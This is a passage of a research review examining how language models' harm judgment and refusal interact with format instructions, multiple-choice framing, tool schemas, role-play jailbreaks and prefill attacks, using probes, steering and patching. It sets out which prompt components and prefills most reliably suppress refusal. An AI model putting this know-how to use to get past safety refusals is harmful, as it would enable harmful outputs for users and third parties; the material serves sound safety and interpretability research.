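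The probe scored between 0.74 and 0.88 on new tasks with familiar kinds of instruction, but only between 0.50 and 0.56, close to guessing, on new kinds. The main experiments covered only five kinds, possibly too few for the probe to learn what they share, but widening the set to 25 didn't help. Heo and colleagues infer that the models have no general direction for following instructions, though a linear probe can't rule out a signal that takes some other form.

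Moving activations along the probe's direction had a modest effect on behaviour. In Mistral, it raised the rate of successful instruction following from 0.58 to 0.64, somewhat more than random directions did. The direction was more sensitive to the prompt's phrasing than to the task's familiarity or the instruction's difficulty. It may therefore partly measure whether the wording suits the model, which is different from a decision to comply.

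The evidence suggests that models represent instructions about form with many specific signals but process them in partly shared ways. Format vectors differ by instruction, one conciseness vector covers many length limits, and a probe trained on some instructions fails on others. The sharing is mainly in the order of processing and in the earliest layers. For refusal, by contrast, Joad and colleagues could steer with any of 11 directions and get nearly the same effect. This difference may come from the behaviours themselves, since refusals all decline the request, while a JSON file and a lowercase paragraph have little in common.

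Researchers therefore can't test separability by comparing a single "instruction following" direction with harm judgment. A vector for a rule that forbids apologies might not be independent of harm judgment, even if a vector for JSON formatting is.

### Format vectors and harmful requests

No study appears to have extracted a format vector and a harm or refusal direction from the same model and compared the two directly. In the closest study, *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested a format vector on harmful requests. They built a JSON vector from harmless prompts, following Stolfo and colleagues, and added it to three chat models. The share of answers in valid JSON rose from 61% to 74% for Llama-2-7B, from 63% to 69% for Llama-3-8B and from 69% to 81% for Gemma-7B.

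Steering the models toward a format also made them less safe. Llama 2 complied with none of 400 plainly worded harmful requests before steering and with 11.5% of them afterwards. A vector meant to make models more compliant had a larger effect, raising Llama 3's rate of harmful answers from 2% to 38.5%. Both vectors made jailbreaks more successful. Format compliance and refusal therefore interact, at least when researchers impose the format through the activations.

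The interaction has several possible causes. The JSON vector might weaken the model's representation of the request as harmful, or it might counteract refusal directly. It might also make an opening brace more likely than "Sorry" as the first token. Or adding any vector of that size might weaken refusal.

Xiong and colleagues favour the explanation that JSON steering weakens safety both by making harmful prompts appear less harmful to the model and by changing the first words of its response. They plotted the activations in two dimensions using t-SNE, which tries to keep similar points close together, and drew a boundary between harmful and harmless prompts. With JSON steering, 58.2% of the harmful prompts landed on the harmless side. But t-SNE distorts distances and directions, so crossing the boundary needn't mean moving along a harm direction in the model. The compliance vector moved only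 slightly more prompts across (60.8%), even though it damaged safety more.

Steering also changed the model's word probabilities most in the first few tokens of the answer. This is consistent with the competition over the first word, which could happen even if the model judged the harm correctly and computed the format separately.

Their own explanation points to a more direct measurement. If a model scores harmfulness as w·h, where w is a harm direction, adding a format vector v changes the score to

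w·(h + αv) = w·h + α(w·v)

The effect on harm judgment then depends on w·v, the overlap between the harm direction and the format vector. In their main analysis, Xiong and colleagues report neither this overlap nor results for a random vector of the same size. That control matters especially because they cite earlier work in which random steering vectors also undermined safety.

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, made this kind of comparison for vectors that control traits such as sycophancy and openness. In six Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, they measured each vector's cosine similarity to a refusal direction and its effect on harmful compliance. Under an attack that dictates the opening of the answer, vectors that pointed away from refusal made the models less safe, and the cosine explained at least 85% of the variation in the effect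 in five of the models. In the smallest model, Qwen 3B, the cosine explained only 2%.

They then removed the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction. This reduced the average effect on safety by only about 15% to 25% in the same five models. The overlap predicts the damage well but seems to cause only a small part of it. Li and colleagues suggest that the vectors may also affect other refusal directions, or that later layers may rebuild the removed part. They derived their refusal direction from harmful and harmless prompts, so it may also contain some harm judgment.

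The same test would be easy to run on a JSON vector. Suppose the vector has length one and a cosine of −0.2 with the refusal direction. Adding it at strength 5 would lower the refusal reading by 1. Removing the overlap would leave about 98% of the vector's length (√(1 − 0.2²)), so it should keep most of its effect on format. If harmful compliance then fell back to zero while the answers stayed in JSON, the format signal could be separated from its effect on refusal. If compliance stayed at 11.5%, something else would have to be the cause, perhaps an overlap with the harm direction or the competition over the first word.

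## Refusal when the prompt demands a fixed answer format

A harmful request with a format instruction tests refusal and format compliance in the same answer. When a user asks for five false rumours about a classmate in a numbered list, a model has four possible responses:

| | Numbered list | Some other form |
|---|---|---|
| **Complies** | Five numbered rumours | A paragraph of rumours |
| **Refuses** | Numbered reasons for declining | "Sorry, I can't help with that" |

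If a model refused a harmful request but still used the numbered list the prompt demanded, that would be the best behavioural evidence that it judges harm and follows instructions independently. A model that could only choose between its usual answer and its usual refusal would drop the list whenever it refused.

A single refusal in list form would prove little, so we need to know how often they occur. Suppose a model refuses 80% of harmful requests, with or without a format instruction, and writes a list 90% of the time when it doesn't refuse a request for one. If the two decisions are independent, 72% of its responses to harmful requests for a list should be refusals in list form (0.8 × 0.9). If refusing switches off format compliance, none will be. The model refuses 80% of the requests in both cases, so counting only refusals would not distinguish them.

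### Refusals inside the format

No study appears to have counted all four outcomes for harmful requests. Some developers want refusals to follow the requested format. *Streamlined Reflective Evolution for Task-Adaptive Self-Refinement Pipelines* (2026) includes a prompt that tells a model to obey rules such as a ban on commas or an exact word count even while refusing, but the prompt doesn't show whether the model does so. OpenAI's API instead has a separate field for refusals, described in *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, and OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* guide warns developers that a safety refusal may not match the JSON layout they asked for. This is a software design decision, so it is weak evidence about how the model computes refusal or format-following.

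Refusals often have a fixed form, which could make them hard to fit into the format a prompt demands. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a taxonomy of refusals, found that 72% of GPT-4o's 144 bare refusals were identical, and that Llama-3.1-8B's 141 mostly followed one short template. A model that has learned to refuse with a stock sentence might fail to put that sentence in a requested list even if it decides on content and form separately. Newer models vary their refusals more and may also give partial answers, which don't fit neatly into either row of the table. OpenAI describes a training method for GPT-5, safe completions, that abandons the strict choice between complying and refusing.

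The closest measurement is of honesty, not harm. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) asked 13 models questions that they could not answer from the input, such as what people were saying in replies to a post when the input gave only the number of replies. Usman varied only the answer format. The table shows how often some of the models invented an answer.

| Model | Prose | JSON with an "insufficient evidence" option | JSON with required fields and no such option |
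|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

When the fields were required, Haiku broke the format in all 40 trials to explain in prose why it could not fill them in. Opus broke the format in 39 of 53 trials, invented an answer in about 7, and answered honestly within the format in the remaining 7 or so. Only Opus ever did both, as another model kept the format but gave up honesty.

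In a second test, Usman gave GPT-5.5 support tickets with no transcript of the customer's call. One required field accepted only a fixed set of sentiments, and GPT-5.5 invented a value in all 20 trials. Another field in the same answer asked for a quotation from the customer, and there it wrote that none was available. The model could evidently tell that the evidence was missing, but indicated this only in the field that allowed it. A model might likewise recognise that a request is harmful but have no acceptable way to express this.

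### Multiple-choice questions with only harmful options

The closest evidence on harmful requests comes from forced-choice questions. In *When Choices Become Risks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 harmful questions in Chinese and English, each with four harmful options and no way to decline. They tested 14 models on these questions in seven formats. The simplest was an open question without the options, and later formats asked the model to choose an option, explain the choice or describe a procedure.

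GPT-4o's rate of harmful answers on the Chinese questions rose from 1.0% when the questions were open to 31.0% when the prompt asked for a choice and an explanation, and DeepSeek V3.2's rose from zero to 72.3%. This format had little effect on Claude Sonnet 4 (5.7%) or GPT-5 (1.7%). All four models had room to refuse in the explanation, so a lack of space can't account for the whole effect of multiple choice.

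Asking for a more detailed answer could bring refusals back. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 78.0% of the Chinese questions when it had to choose and explain, but to only 6.0% when the prompt also demanded a concrete procedure. This drop is hard to explain if the answer format simply overrides refusal. The demand for a procedure probably made the harm more obvious, and if so, the model was still assessing harm during the multiple-choice task. Refusals recovered less on questions written by other models, which may have been less clearly harmful.

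Chen and colleagues also kept the harmful question but changed the options. When they removed the options, GPT-4o's rate of harmful answers fell from 31.0% to 8.7%. In four models, the rate of detailed harmful answers was between 27% and 71% with harmful options, and 2% or less with benign ones. The researchers conclude that the multiple-choice task alone does not explain the loss of safety. But the models still usually picked one of the benign options, so the format may have suppressed refusal in both versions and led to harmful answers only when the options were harmful.

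The most useful variant adds a fifth option, which is to refuse. Choosing it is a refusal in the requested format. These are the rates of harmful answers on the English questions:

| Model | Harmful options only | Refusal option added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.3% | 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.7% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 34.3% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.0% | 1.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.0% | 64.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.7% | 6.7% |

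The more capable models mostly chose the refusal option. Since the question and the harmful options had not changed, the simplest explanation is that these models could detect the harm but had lacked a way to refuse in the required format. The option might also have made refusal more likely by suggesting it. Adding the option to harmless questions would show how large this effect is.

Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, chose the refusal option for only 2.0% of the questions, refused outside the options for 33.3%, and gave a harmful answer to the remaining 64.7%. About 94% of its refusals therefore broke the format. In this model, refusal and format compliance seem to conflict even when the prompt offers a way to satisfy both. Usman found that the same model also rarely used the "insufficient evidence" option, so it may have a general difficulty with declining to answer within a fixed format.

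A small fine-tuning experiment suggests that this conflict is not fixed. Chen and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B only to refuse harmful multiple-choice questions, and it began refusing harmless ones too. They then trained it on 210 harmful questions with refusals and 210 harmless questions with answers, all in the multiple-choice format. On 60 new harmful questions, the rate of harmful answers fell from 65.0% to zero, and the model refused none of 60 new harmless ones. The model can thus learn to base refusal on either format or content, depending on which of the two distinguishes the training examples.

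### Invalid options and changes of format

Models also follow format instructions at the expense of judgments unrelated to harm, such as whether an answer is correct. In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) gave models simple sums with two wrong answers and told them to respond only with A or B. GPT-4o never objected or gave the right sum, although it scored 100% when one of the options was correct. In one comparison, the share of replies that rejected the options or gave the right answer was 9% with the instruction to respond only with a letter and 84% without it.

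They also tried 50 questions on which both options were unsafe or plainly wrong, such as two bad ways to dispose of motor oil. GPT-4o refused to choose in 88% of these cases, and in 68% when the prompt required it to pick one. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* cites this work as evidence that models fail to abstain from invalid options, but the results on the unsafe questions show almost the reverse. Although GPT-4o followed the instruction to give a letter for every sum whose options were all wrong, it usually broke that instruction when the options were dangerous, evidently because of the potential harm.

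The unsafe options were easy to reject, though, because the questions were harmless and neither option was a good answer. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the user wanted something harmful and every option helped with it. That difference probably explains much of the gap between the two results.

The answer letter a model picks is also weak evidence of how it evaluates the options. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) suggests that a model may pick the least incorrect option without classifying it as correct. A model that picks one of four harmful options may still represent all four as harmful.

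Gringras (2026) found in *Safety Under Scaffolding* that switching the same items between multiple-choice and open-ended formats changed measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points. This result has limited relevance here because the items tested social bias, truthfulness and sycophancy, not refusal of harmful requests. He also scored the two formats differently, extracting the letter from multiple-choice answers and using another model to judge the open-ended ones, and he attributes the gap to measurement rather than a change in underlying safety.

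### Inside a model that must answer with a letter

Unlike these behavioural studies, *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, by Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, examines what happens inside the model. The study uses the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a benchmark of 3,668 four-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. To make an open-ended version, the researchers removed the answer options and reworded about a fifth of the questions so that they still made sense.

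Llama-3.1-8B responded to each open question ten times, and Qwen3-8B responded eight times. Llama refused in about 10% of its responses and Qwen in about 1%, so most questions produced little refusal for a fixed format to suppress. The analysis of Llama therefore focuses on questions it refused at least six times out of ten.

In multiple-choice form, both models almost always answered with a letter, even on questions they had refused in open form. They were about as accurate on these as on questions they had never refused. The models had the knowledge to answer in both formats, and the format determined whether they used it.

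#### When the letter and the refusal form

To follow the decision through the layers, the researchers used a *tuned lens*, which estimates what word the model would produce if it had to answer from an intermediate layer. The lens learns a matrix A and an offset b for each layer that turn its activation h into an approximation of the final one. It then applies the model's own last steps to get a probability for each token y:

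p(y) = softmax(W · LN(Ah + b))_y

LN is the model's final normalisation, and W converts the result into a score for every token. The researchers used the word "I" as a marker of refusal for Llama, which opened 99.5% of its refusals in the open format and 1.7% of its other answers with that word. For Qwen, they used both "I" and "As".

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct letter becomes likely (multiple choice) | Layers 15–18 | Layers 22–25 |
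| Refusal word builds up (open question) | Layers 11–25 | Layers 16–35 |

When the prompt is multiple choice, the answer letter appears abruptly, while the refusal word stays near zero at every layer. The letter rises in the same way whether or not the model would have refused the question in open-ended form. The paper describes this as a fast route to a letter that pre-empts a slower build-up of refusal.

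But in Llama, the refusal word starts to build up at layer 11 on open questions, four layers before the letter becomes likely on multiple-choice ones. If refusal failed on multiple-choice questions only because the letter overtook it, some sign of refusal should appear in those four layers. The lens is also biased towards the final output, because the researchers trained it to match the model's last-layer predictions, using a separate lens for each format. A lens trained on prompts where the answer is nearly always a letter may not reveal a refusal signal that never reaches the output.

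#### Distance from the refusal direction

A second measurement does not depend on the next word. The researchers computed a refusal direction from refused and answered prompts in another dataset, then measured its cosine similarity with Llama's activations at layer 11. For questions that Llama mostly refused in open form, the results were:

| Prompts | Cosine with the refusal direction |
|---|---|
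| Harmless reference prompts | about 0.03 |
| WMDP, multiple choice | 0.035–0.038 |
| WMDP, open question | 0.11–0.12 |
| Harmful reference prompts | about 0.34 |

The multiple-choice figure is about a third of the figure for open questions. The open questions fall about 27% of the way from the harmless reference to the harmful one, and the multiple-choice versions about 2%. Qwen showed a similar ordering, but the researchers call that result suggestive because all its values were close to zero and the groups were small (40 and 27 questions).

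The cosine between an activation and the refusal direction can fall because the refusal component shrinks or because unrelated content, here about options and letters, makes the activation longer. Suppose an activation of length 10 has 1.2 units along the refusal direction, for a cosine of 0.12. If the refusal component stayed the same, the activation would have to become three times as long to bring the cosine down to 0.04. That is a large change, so added content probably isn't the whole explanation. Reporting the refusal component as well as the cosine would settle this.

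#### The instruction that makes the difference

The multiple-choice prompts differed from the open ones in several ways, so the researchers took them apart. They kept the question and its four options and added either nothing, a *role sentence* that presents the item as a multiple-choice question with one correct answer, or the role sentence plus a *format instruction* to reply with only a letter. (The role sentence gives the model no character to play, unlike role-play prompts, which can carry output instructions of their own.)

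The test used 154 questions that Llama mostly refused in open form but answered correctly in multiple-choice form. Without the format instruction, the probability of the refusal word was about 0.5. With the role sentence alone, it was between 0.34 and 0.52. Adding the format instruction to the role sentence lowered it to about 0.05 and raised the probability of the correct letter to about 0.75. The result was the same for three wordings and for placement in either the system prompt or the user's turn. Qwen also committed to a letter only when the format instruction was present.

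This is the cleanest comparison in the study because the question and options stay the same. It shows that an instruction about the form of the answer is enough to stop Llama from refusing, while providing options alone is not. The result also agrees with what Góral and colleagues found when they removed the letter instruction.

However, an instruction to write a single letter and nothing else also forbids every ordinary refusal, so the effect could come from that prohibition and have little to do with format in general. A numbered list or a word limit would be a better test, since the model could obey it while refusing. The researchers measured only the output probabilities for this comparison. They did not report whether the format instruction lowers the cosine at layer 11, so the lower cosine could come from the options or some other difference between the prompts.

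#### Switching off the letter heads

To test whether the letter competes with refusal, the researchers ranked attention heads by how much each directly promotes the tokens A, B, C and D. When they switched off the top ten in Llama, the probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and the probability of the refusal word rose from about 0.007 to 0.05. Switching off ten random heads in the same layers changed neither probability by much.

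The random control shows that these particular heads matter, but the probability of refusal rises only to 0.05, far below the 0.5 that Llama showed without the format instruction. In Qwen, the letter answer was harder to remove, and refusal did not return. It also did not return in Llama when a system prompt demanded a letter, which is the kind of instruction that originally suppressed refusal.

Even the rise to 0.05 might not mean that the ablation released a refusal mechanism. Probabilities add up to 1, so making the letters less likely makes other words more likely. Suppose the combined probability of the four letters falls from 95% to 70%. The combined probability of all other words then rises from 5% to 30%, and if each keeps its share, the refusal word also becomes six times as likely, going from 0.007 to about 0.04. In that case, the heads would compete with refusal only by promoting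 a different first word. Letting the model finish its answers would also help identify refusals, because "I" can begin a sentence such as "I think the answer is B".

These heads are in layers 24 to 31, but the cosine with the refusal direction is already low at layer 11 and the letter is already likely by layer 18. Late heads can't affect earlier layers in the same run. The experiment therefore gives some evidence of competition near the output, but something in earlier layers must keep the activations away from the refusal direction.

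### Does the format weaken harm judgment?

A fixed answer format could reduce refusals at any of three stages. If it makes the model judge the request as less harmful, internal readings of both harm and refusal should fall. If it leaves that judgment intact but weakens the decision to refuse, only the refusal reading should fall. If it changes only the first word of the answer, both readings should stay high until the model selects that word.

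The low cosine at layer 11 is evidence against a change in expression alone. It can't distinguish the other two explanations, because *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* measured no separate harm direction. Its refusal direction probably mixes harm and refusal, since the prompts a model refuses tend to be more harmful, so a drop along it could mean less of either. In its discussion, the paper extends Zhao and colleagues' separation of harm from refusal to a new setting, but it doesn't repeat their measurement in that setting.

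The stronger models' behaviour suggests that harm judgment often survives a fixed answer format. They switched to refusing once Chen and colleagues added a refusal option, and to avoid an unsafe choice, GPT-4o usually disobeyed the instruction to answer with a letter. But the researchers examined the activations of two other models, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly used the refusal option.

Evidence from another kind of format suggests that harm judgment itself can weaken. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, studied models that can call external tools, which developers usually describe in a *schema*, a JSON layout that lists each function and its arguments. The schema is part of the input and doesn't demand a particular answer format, although it implies that the model should reply with a tool call. Llama-3.1-8B refused 58% of harmful requests as a chatbot, but 3% of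 the same requests when the prompt also contained an agent's instructions and tools.

Pan and colleagues computed a direction from harmful and harmless chatbot requests and measured how well it separated new harmful requests from new harmless ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Input | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
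| Chatbot with a longer prompt | 0.916 | 0.867 | 0.904 |
| Agent, tools in a schema | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Agent, same tools in plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
| Agent, schema with nonsense words | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |

Rewriting the tools in plain text restored much of the separation, while replacing their names and descriptions with nonsense words restored little, so the layout matters more than what the tools do. But some of the apparent loss comes from applying a direction computed from chatbot prompts to agent prompts. When the researchers computed a new direction from agent prompts, Llama's score was 0.834, recovering about half of the drop from 0.927 to 0.740. The forced-letter study may overstate the loss in the same way if its direction fits multiple-choice prompts less well than open ones.

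They then measured the average change in Llama's activations when the same tools appeared in a schema instead of plain text. For harmful requests, this change pointed away from the refusal direction at every layer. For harmless requests, it pointed away in the early layers and towards it in the later ones. If the model simply added a format signal to an independent harm signal, the change would be the same for both kinds of request:

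(harm + schema) − (harm + text) = schema − text

The harm term cancels. The two averages differed, so harm and format must interact somewhere in the network, at least for this kind of format.

Subtracting the average change for harmful requests from the activations partly reversed its effect on behaviour:

| Response to a harmful request | No steering | Strength 4 | Strength 8 | Strength 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
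| Refuses | 5% | 47.5% | 20% | 0% |
| Makes a harmful tool call | 95% | 45% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Gives invalid output | 0% | 7.5% | 77.5% | 100% |

At strength 4, the model refused far more often and its output was mostly still valid. At higher strengths, harmful tool calls disappeared mainly because the model stopped producing usable text. The paper compares the direction's angle with those of random directions but doesn't report steering the model with random directions, so part of the increase in refusals might come from disrupting the tool call.

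The best evidence on harm judgment comes from a safeguard that Pan and colleagues built. Before acting, the model is asked whether carrying out the request would be unsafe, and a "yes" leads to a refusal. They tested this check with the tools presented in a schema and in plain text. The harmful requests were the same in both versions, so the refusal rates roughly measure how often each model judged them unsafe.

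| Model | Refused, schema during the check | Refused, plain text during the check |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.2% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.9% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 70.5% | 79.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66.4% | 57.4% |

In the two smaller models, the schema greatly reduced the number of requests they treated as unsafe. The models were asked about safety directly and could answer "yes", so an inability to express their judgment can't easily explain the drop. However, the schema may have led Llama to make a tool call instead of answering the question, which would lower the number without changing its judgment. The effect was small in Gemini and reversed in GPT-5.4 mini, so a format that appears to impair harm judgment in one model may leave it largely intact in another.

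## Role-play and prefilled answers traced inside the model

A jailbreak, like a fixed answer format, could weaken a model's harm judgment, or it could leave that judgment intact but prevent it from leading to refusal. Measuring the model's internal representations of harm and refusal can help distinguish the two cases.

### Role-play taken apart

In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) divided role-play prompts into a persona for the model to adopt, a scenario that makes the request part of a story or exercise, and closing instructions that set the task, rules and output format. They wrote four such prompts and tested them on four Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with two sets of harmful requests. Refusal rates ranged from 41% to 99% for the plain requests and fell to about 10% or less with role-play, averaged over the four prompts.

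The closing instructions involve instruction following and, in part, format compliance, so this is one of the few studies that vary such instructions together with harm. But it always adds or removes them as a block, so it can't isolate the effect of format.

The researchers paired each harmful request with a harmless twin on the same topic, with the same grammatical form and the same kind of output. They then measured the difference in means between the two groups, which they call the contrast, over the tokens of the request and again over the template tokens that open the model's turn. If r is the contrast for plain requests and δ the contrast for the same requests inside a role-play prompt, the projection score is

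ρ = (δ·r) / (r·r)

A score of 1 means the contrast is as strong as usual along its usual direction, and 0 means nothing is left along that direction. The score falls if the contrast shrinks or turns away from that direction. At the start of Llama's answers, the contrast had 29% of its usual length and a cosine of 0.47 with its usual direction. Multiplying these gives roughly the reported score of 0.14.

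The table gives the range across Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 in the last quarter of their layers. (The fourth model, Qwen3, never kept refusing under role-play, so it allows no comparison.)

| Place | Role-play ended the refusal | The model still refused |
|---|---|---|
| Request | 0.75–0.80 | 0.74–0.83 |
| Start of the answer | 0.09–0.14 | 0.26–0.30 |

The scores at the request are nearly the same in both columns, so a weaker harm judgment doesn't seem to explain why some refusals disappeared. The difference appears only where the answer begins, so it looks as if the harm judgment no longer led to refusal in those cases.

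The low score at the start of the answer reveals little about how the link breaks, because it may only reflect the model's decision to answer. Given plain requests, a model mostly refuses the harmful one and answers its harmless counterpart. Under successful role-play it answers both, so any part of the activations that tracks the decision no longer differs between the two requests. However, the score doesn't depend on the decision alone, since the models that still refused scored only about 0.3.

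The architecture also guarantees some of the harm reading's survival at the request. Earlier tokens can't attend to later ones, and the closing instructions come after the request, so only the persona and scenario could have weakened the reading there. The comparisons for Llama and Qwen are also less clean because their plain prompts included a standard system message and their role-play prompts did not. Gemma accepts no system messages, so its comparison avoids this problem, and its scores of 0.80 and 0.11 show the same pattern.

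### Scenario and closing instructions together

Chowdhury and colleagues also tested every combination of the three parts. These are the averages for Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5:

| Parts around the request | Refuses | Gives harmful help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 13.9% |
| Persona | 73.3% | 17.7% |
| Scenario | 64.0% | 19.3% |
| Instructions | 64.6% | 26.4% |
| Persona and scenario | 23.6% | 50.5% |
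| Persona and instructions | 40.3% | 50.9% |
| Scenario and instructions | 23.7% | 65.8% |
| All three | 4.4% | 80.2% |

The scenario raised harmful compliance by about 5 percentage points on its own and by 39 when the closing instructions were already there. With Qwen3 included, adding the scenario to the instructions raised compliance by 38.4 points, and adding the instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7. The scenario's effect was 35.0 points larger with the instructions than without them (the interaction).

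An interaction in the rates can appear even when the parts' effects simply add up inside the model. Suppose a model stops refusing once the pressure to comply reaches 2, and the scenario and the instructions each add 1. Only the two together would end the refusal. The interaction estimate also depends on how a judge model labelled the answers. The judge marked about 16% of them as uncertain, and relabelling these and the unclassified answers in the least favourable way could reverse the interaction's sign. The 38.4- and 53.7-point effects would shrink but stay positive.

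In the table, the models refused as often when given a persona and a scenario as when given a scenario and instructions, but they gave harmful help 15 points more often with the instructions. Once a model has stopped refusing, explicit instructions about the task and output seem to make its answer more useful to the attacker.

### Reversing the change

To test whether the activations at the start of the answer control refusal, Chowdhury and colleagues steered them towards their average without the scenario, while leaving the scenario in the prompt. They applied the same edit to the harmless twins. The changes are in percentage points:

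| Model | Harmful compliance | Refusal of harmless twins |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | −71.7 | +87.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −54.5 | +33.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −36.5 | +13.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | −13.2 | +0.3 |

In Gemma, the edit made the model refuse nearly everything. The activations clearly influence refusal, but reversing the scenario's average effect mostly adds refusal, like the refusal directions that Joad and colleagues compared to a single control knob. It does not make the model's response depend on harm again.

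Patching was more selective. In Llama, the researchers replaced the outputs of chosen components with their outputs for the same request with one part of the role-play removed. When that part was the scenario, patching three heads in layer 15 reduced harmful compliance by 56.2 points. When it was the closing instructions, the largest effects came from patching the MLP in layer 10 (33.3 points) and three heads in layer 12 (29.5 points). Patching random groups without any of the selected heads had no comparable effect. A random group that included one of the selected layer-15 heads reduced harmful compliance by 37.2 points, so that head probably accounts for much of the layer-15 result.

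The scenario and the instructions therefore affect refusal partly through different components. The reverse intervention had a smaller effect. Inserting the layer-15 outputs into a prompt without the scenario raised harmful compliance by 20.5 points, and inserting the layer-12 outputs into a prompt without the instructions raised it by only 1.2. These heads help sustain the jailbreak but can't produce most of its effect alone.

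The layer-15 patch hardly changed refusals of the harmless twins, but this is weak evidence that it restores refusal only where there is harm. Only 14% of the unpatched answers to those twins were useful, and 57% were repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant, so there was little good behaviour for the patch to damage.

It is also unclear what the layer-15 heads compute. Chowdhury and colleagues thought the heads might distinguish acting out a scenario from analysing it. Copying the heads' outputs from prompts with instructions to carry out an activity into prompts with instructions to analyse it reduced harmful compliance by 44 to 59 points. But copying between two wordings of the analysis instruction also lowered compliance by 12.5 points in one case and raised it by 25 in another, so the heads respond to the wording as well as to any such distinction. The researchers also did not show that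 the patches work by restoring the contrast between harmful and harmless requests.

### Harmful requests with a prefilled answer

A prefill attack starts the model's answer with agreeable words without changing the prompt. Because the prefill comes after the prompt, the prompt's activations are the same with and without it. The prefill therefore can't change any harm judgment the model made there, so the useful measurements are how strong that judgment was and how often the model refused.

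*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* reports results for both role-play and prefilled answers in four small chat models. A probe trained on harmful and everyday requests scored harmfulness from 0 to 1.

| Model | Refusal, plain | Refusal, prefilled | Harm score of requests it then answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 3% | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98% | 5% | 0.98 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 63% | 0% | 0.96 |
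| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 100% | 0% | 0.91 |

Everyday requests scored about 0.06 in the smallest Qwen model. Refusal fell somewhat less in larger models, from 98% to 24% in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 100% to 15% in a 14-billion-parameter Phi-3 model.

These results are the clearest case of a broken link between harm judgment and refusal, provided that the probe measures harm. It might instead have detected an intention to refuse. It used activations at the last token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations group by refusal more than by harm. Harm and refusal also largely coincided in its training requests, since three of the four models refused nearly all the harmful ones. However, when tested on harmless requests that sound alarming, the smallest Qwen model refused 59% of them, but their average probe score was only 0.23, so the probe followed harm more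 closely than refusal.

The harm judgment also kept some influence when the attack was weaker. When the prefilled opening was less committal, the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered 29. The harm score predicted which requests it would refuse with an accuracy of 0.63 to 0.72, depending on the layer, where 0.5 is chance. This is modest evidence from a small sample, but it suggests that a strong prefill overrides a signal that can otherwise affect the decision.

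### Why the opening words are hard to abandon

To find where the prefill takes effect, the study added the harm direction back to the activations at different points in the answer, covering the prefill and the next 18 tokens.

| Place of the edit | Refusal |
|---|---|
| Whole stretch | 41% |
| First half | 42% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |
| Opening token only | 9% |

The first half was enough to get the full effect. It includes the prefill, which was essential. Adding the direction only to the tokens the model had generated restored refusal in at most 3% of cases. In a similar run, the harm direction restored refusal in 48% of cases and random directions in 14%, so part of the effect comes from disturbing the answer.

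A stronger edit used the difference between the model's activations early in a normal refusal and early in a prefilled answer. Adding this difference to the first half restored refusal for 74% of new harmful requests, while a random direction of equal size restored none. The edit also raised refusals of harmless requests from 12% to 18%. The result is better evidence about refusal than about harm judgment, because the difference includes everything that distinguishes a refusal already under way from a compliant answer.

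These edits don't show whether the prefill suppresses a safety mechanism or just commits the model to a certain kind of text. The study then stopped early answer tokens from attending to the prefill, and refusals rose from 3% to 24%. When it instead removed an equal amount of attention to other tokens, the refusal rate was 1%. Taken alone, the increase could mean that a suppressed safety mechanism had recovered.

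The base model is a useful comparison because it has no trained refusal to suppress. Blocking attention to the prefill cut its rate of harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the matched control left it at 64%. In a larger base model, the rate fell from 68% to 30%, with the control at 66%. Most of the prefill's effect therefore looks like ordinary text continuation. Safety training affects where the probability freed by blocking attention goes. The chat model shifted 0.24 of it to refusal words, compared with 0.03 for the base model.

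This narrows Wei and colleagues' account of competing objectives. In their experiments, the user asked the model to begin with an agreeable phrase, so following instructions was part of the conflict. A prefill supplies the phrase directly, so refusal competes mainly with text prediction. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether instruction following and refusal are separate.

### The search for a refusal circuit

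The study also looked for a small set of components responsible for refusal. It switched off the 336 attention heads in the smallest Qwen model one at a time, and the model still refused every harmful request. Switching off a middle layer of attention made no difference either. Removing the first attention layer, or all of them, stopped the refusals only because the model then produced gibberish.

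Under the weaker prefill, no single direction predicted the decision with more than 0.73 accuracy, while a probe that could combine many directions reached about 0.85. The decision therefore seems to be spread over several directions in this model, but in SmolLM2 a single direction predicted it as accurately as the full probe.

The search was limited because removing one head at a time can't reveal a group of heads that compensate for one another, and Frank ended most of Phi-4-mini's refusals by removing ten heads together. The study also did not test individual MLP neurons or features from a learned dictionary. Its results don't contradict the finding that projecting out one direction at every layer and token can remove refusal, because that intervention changes far more than one component.

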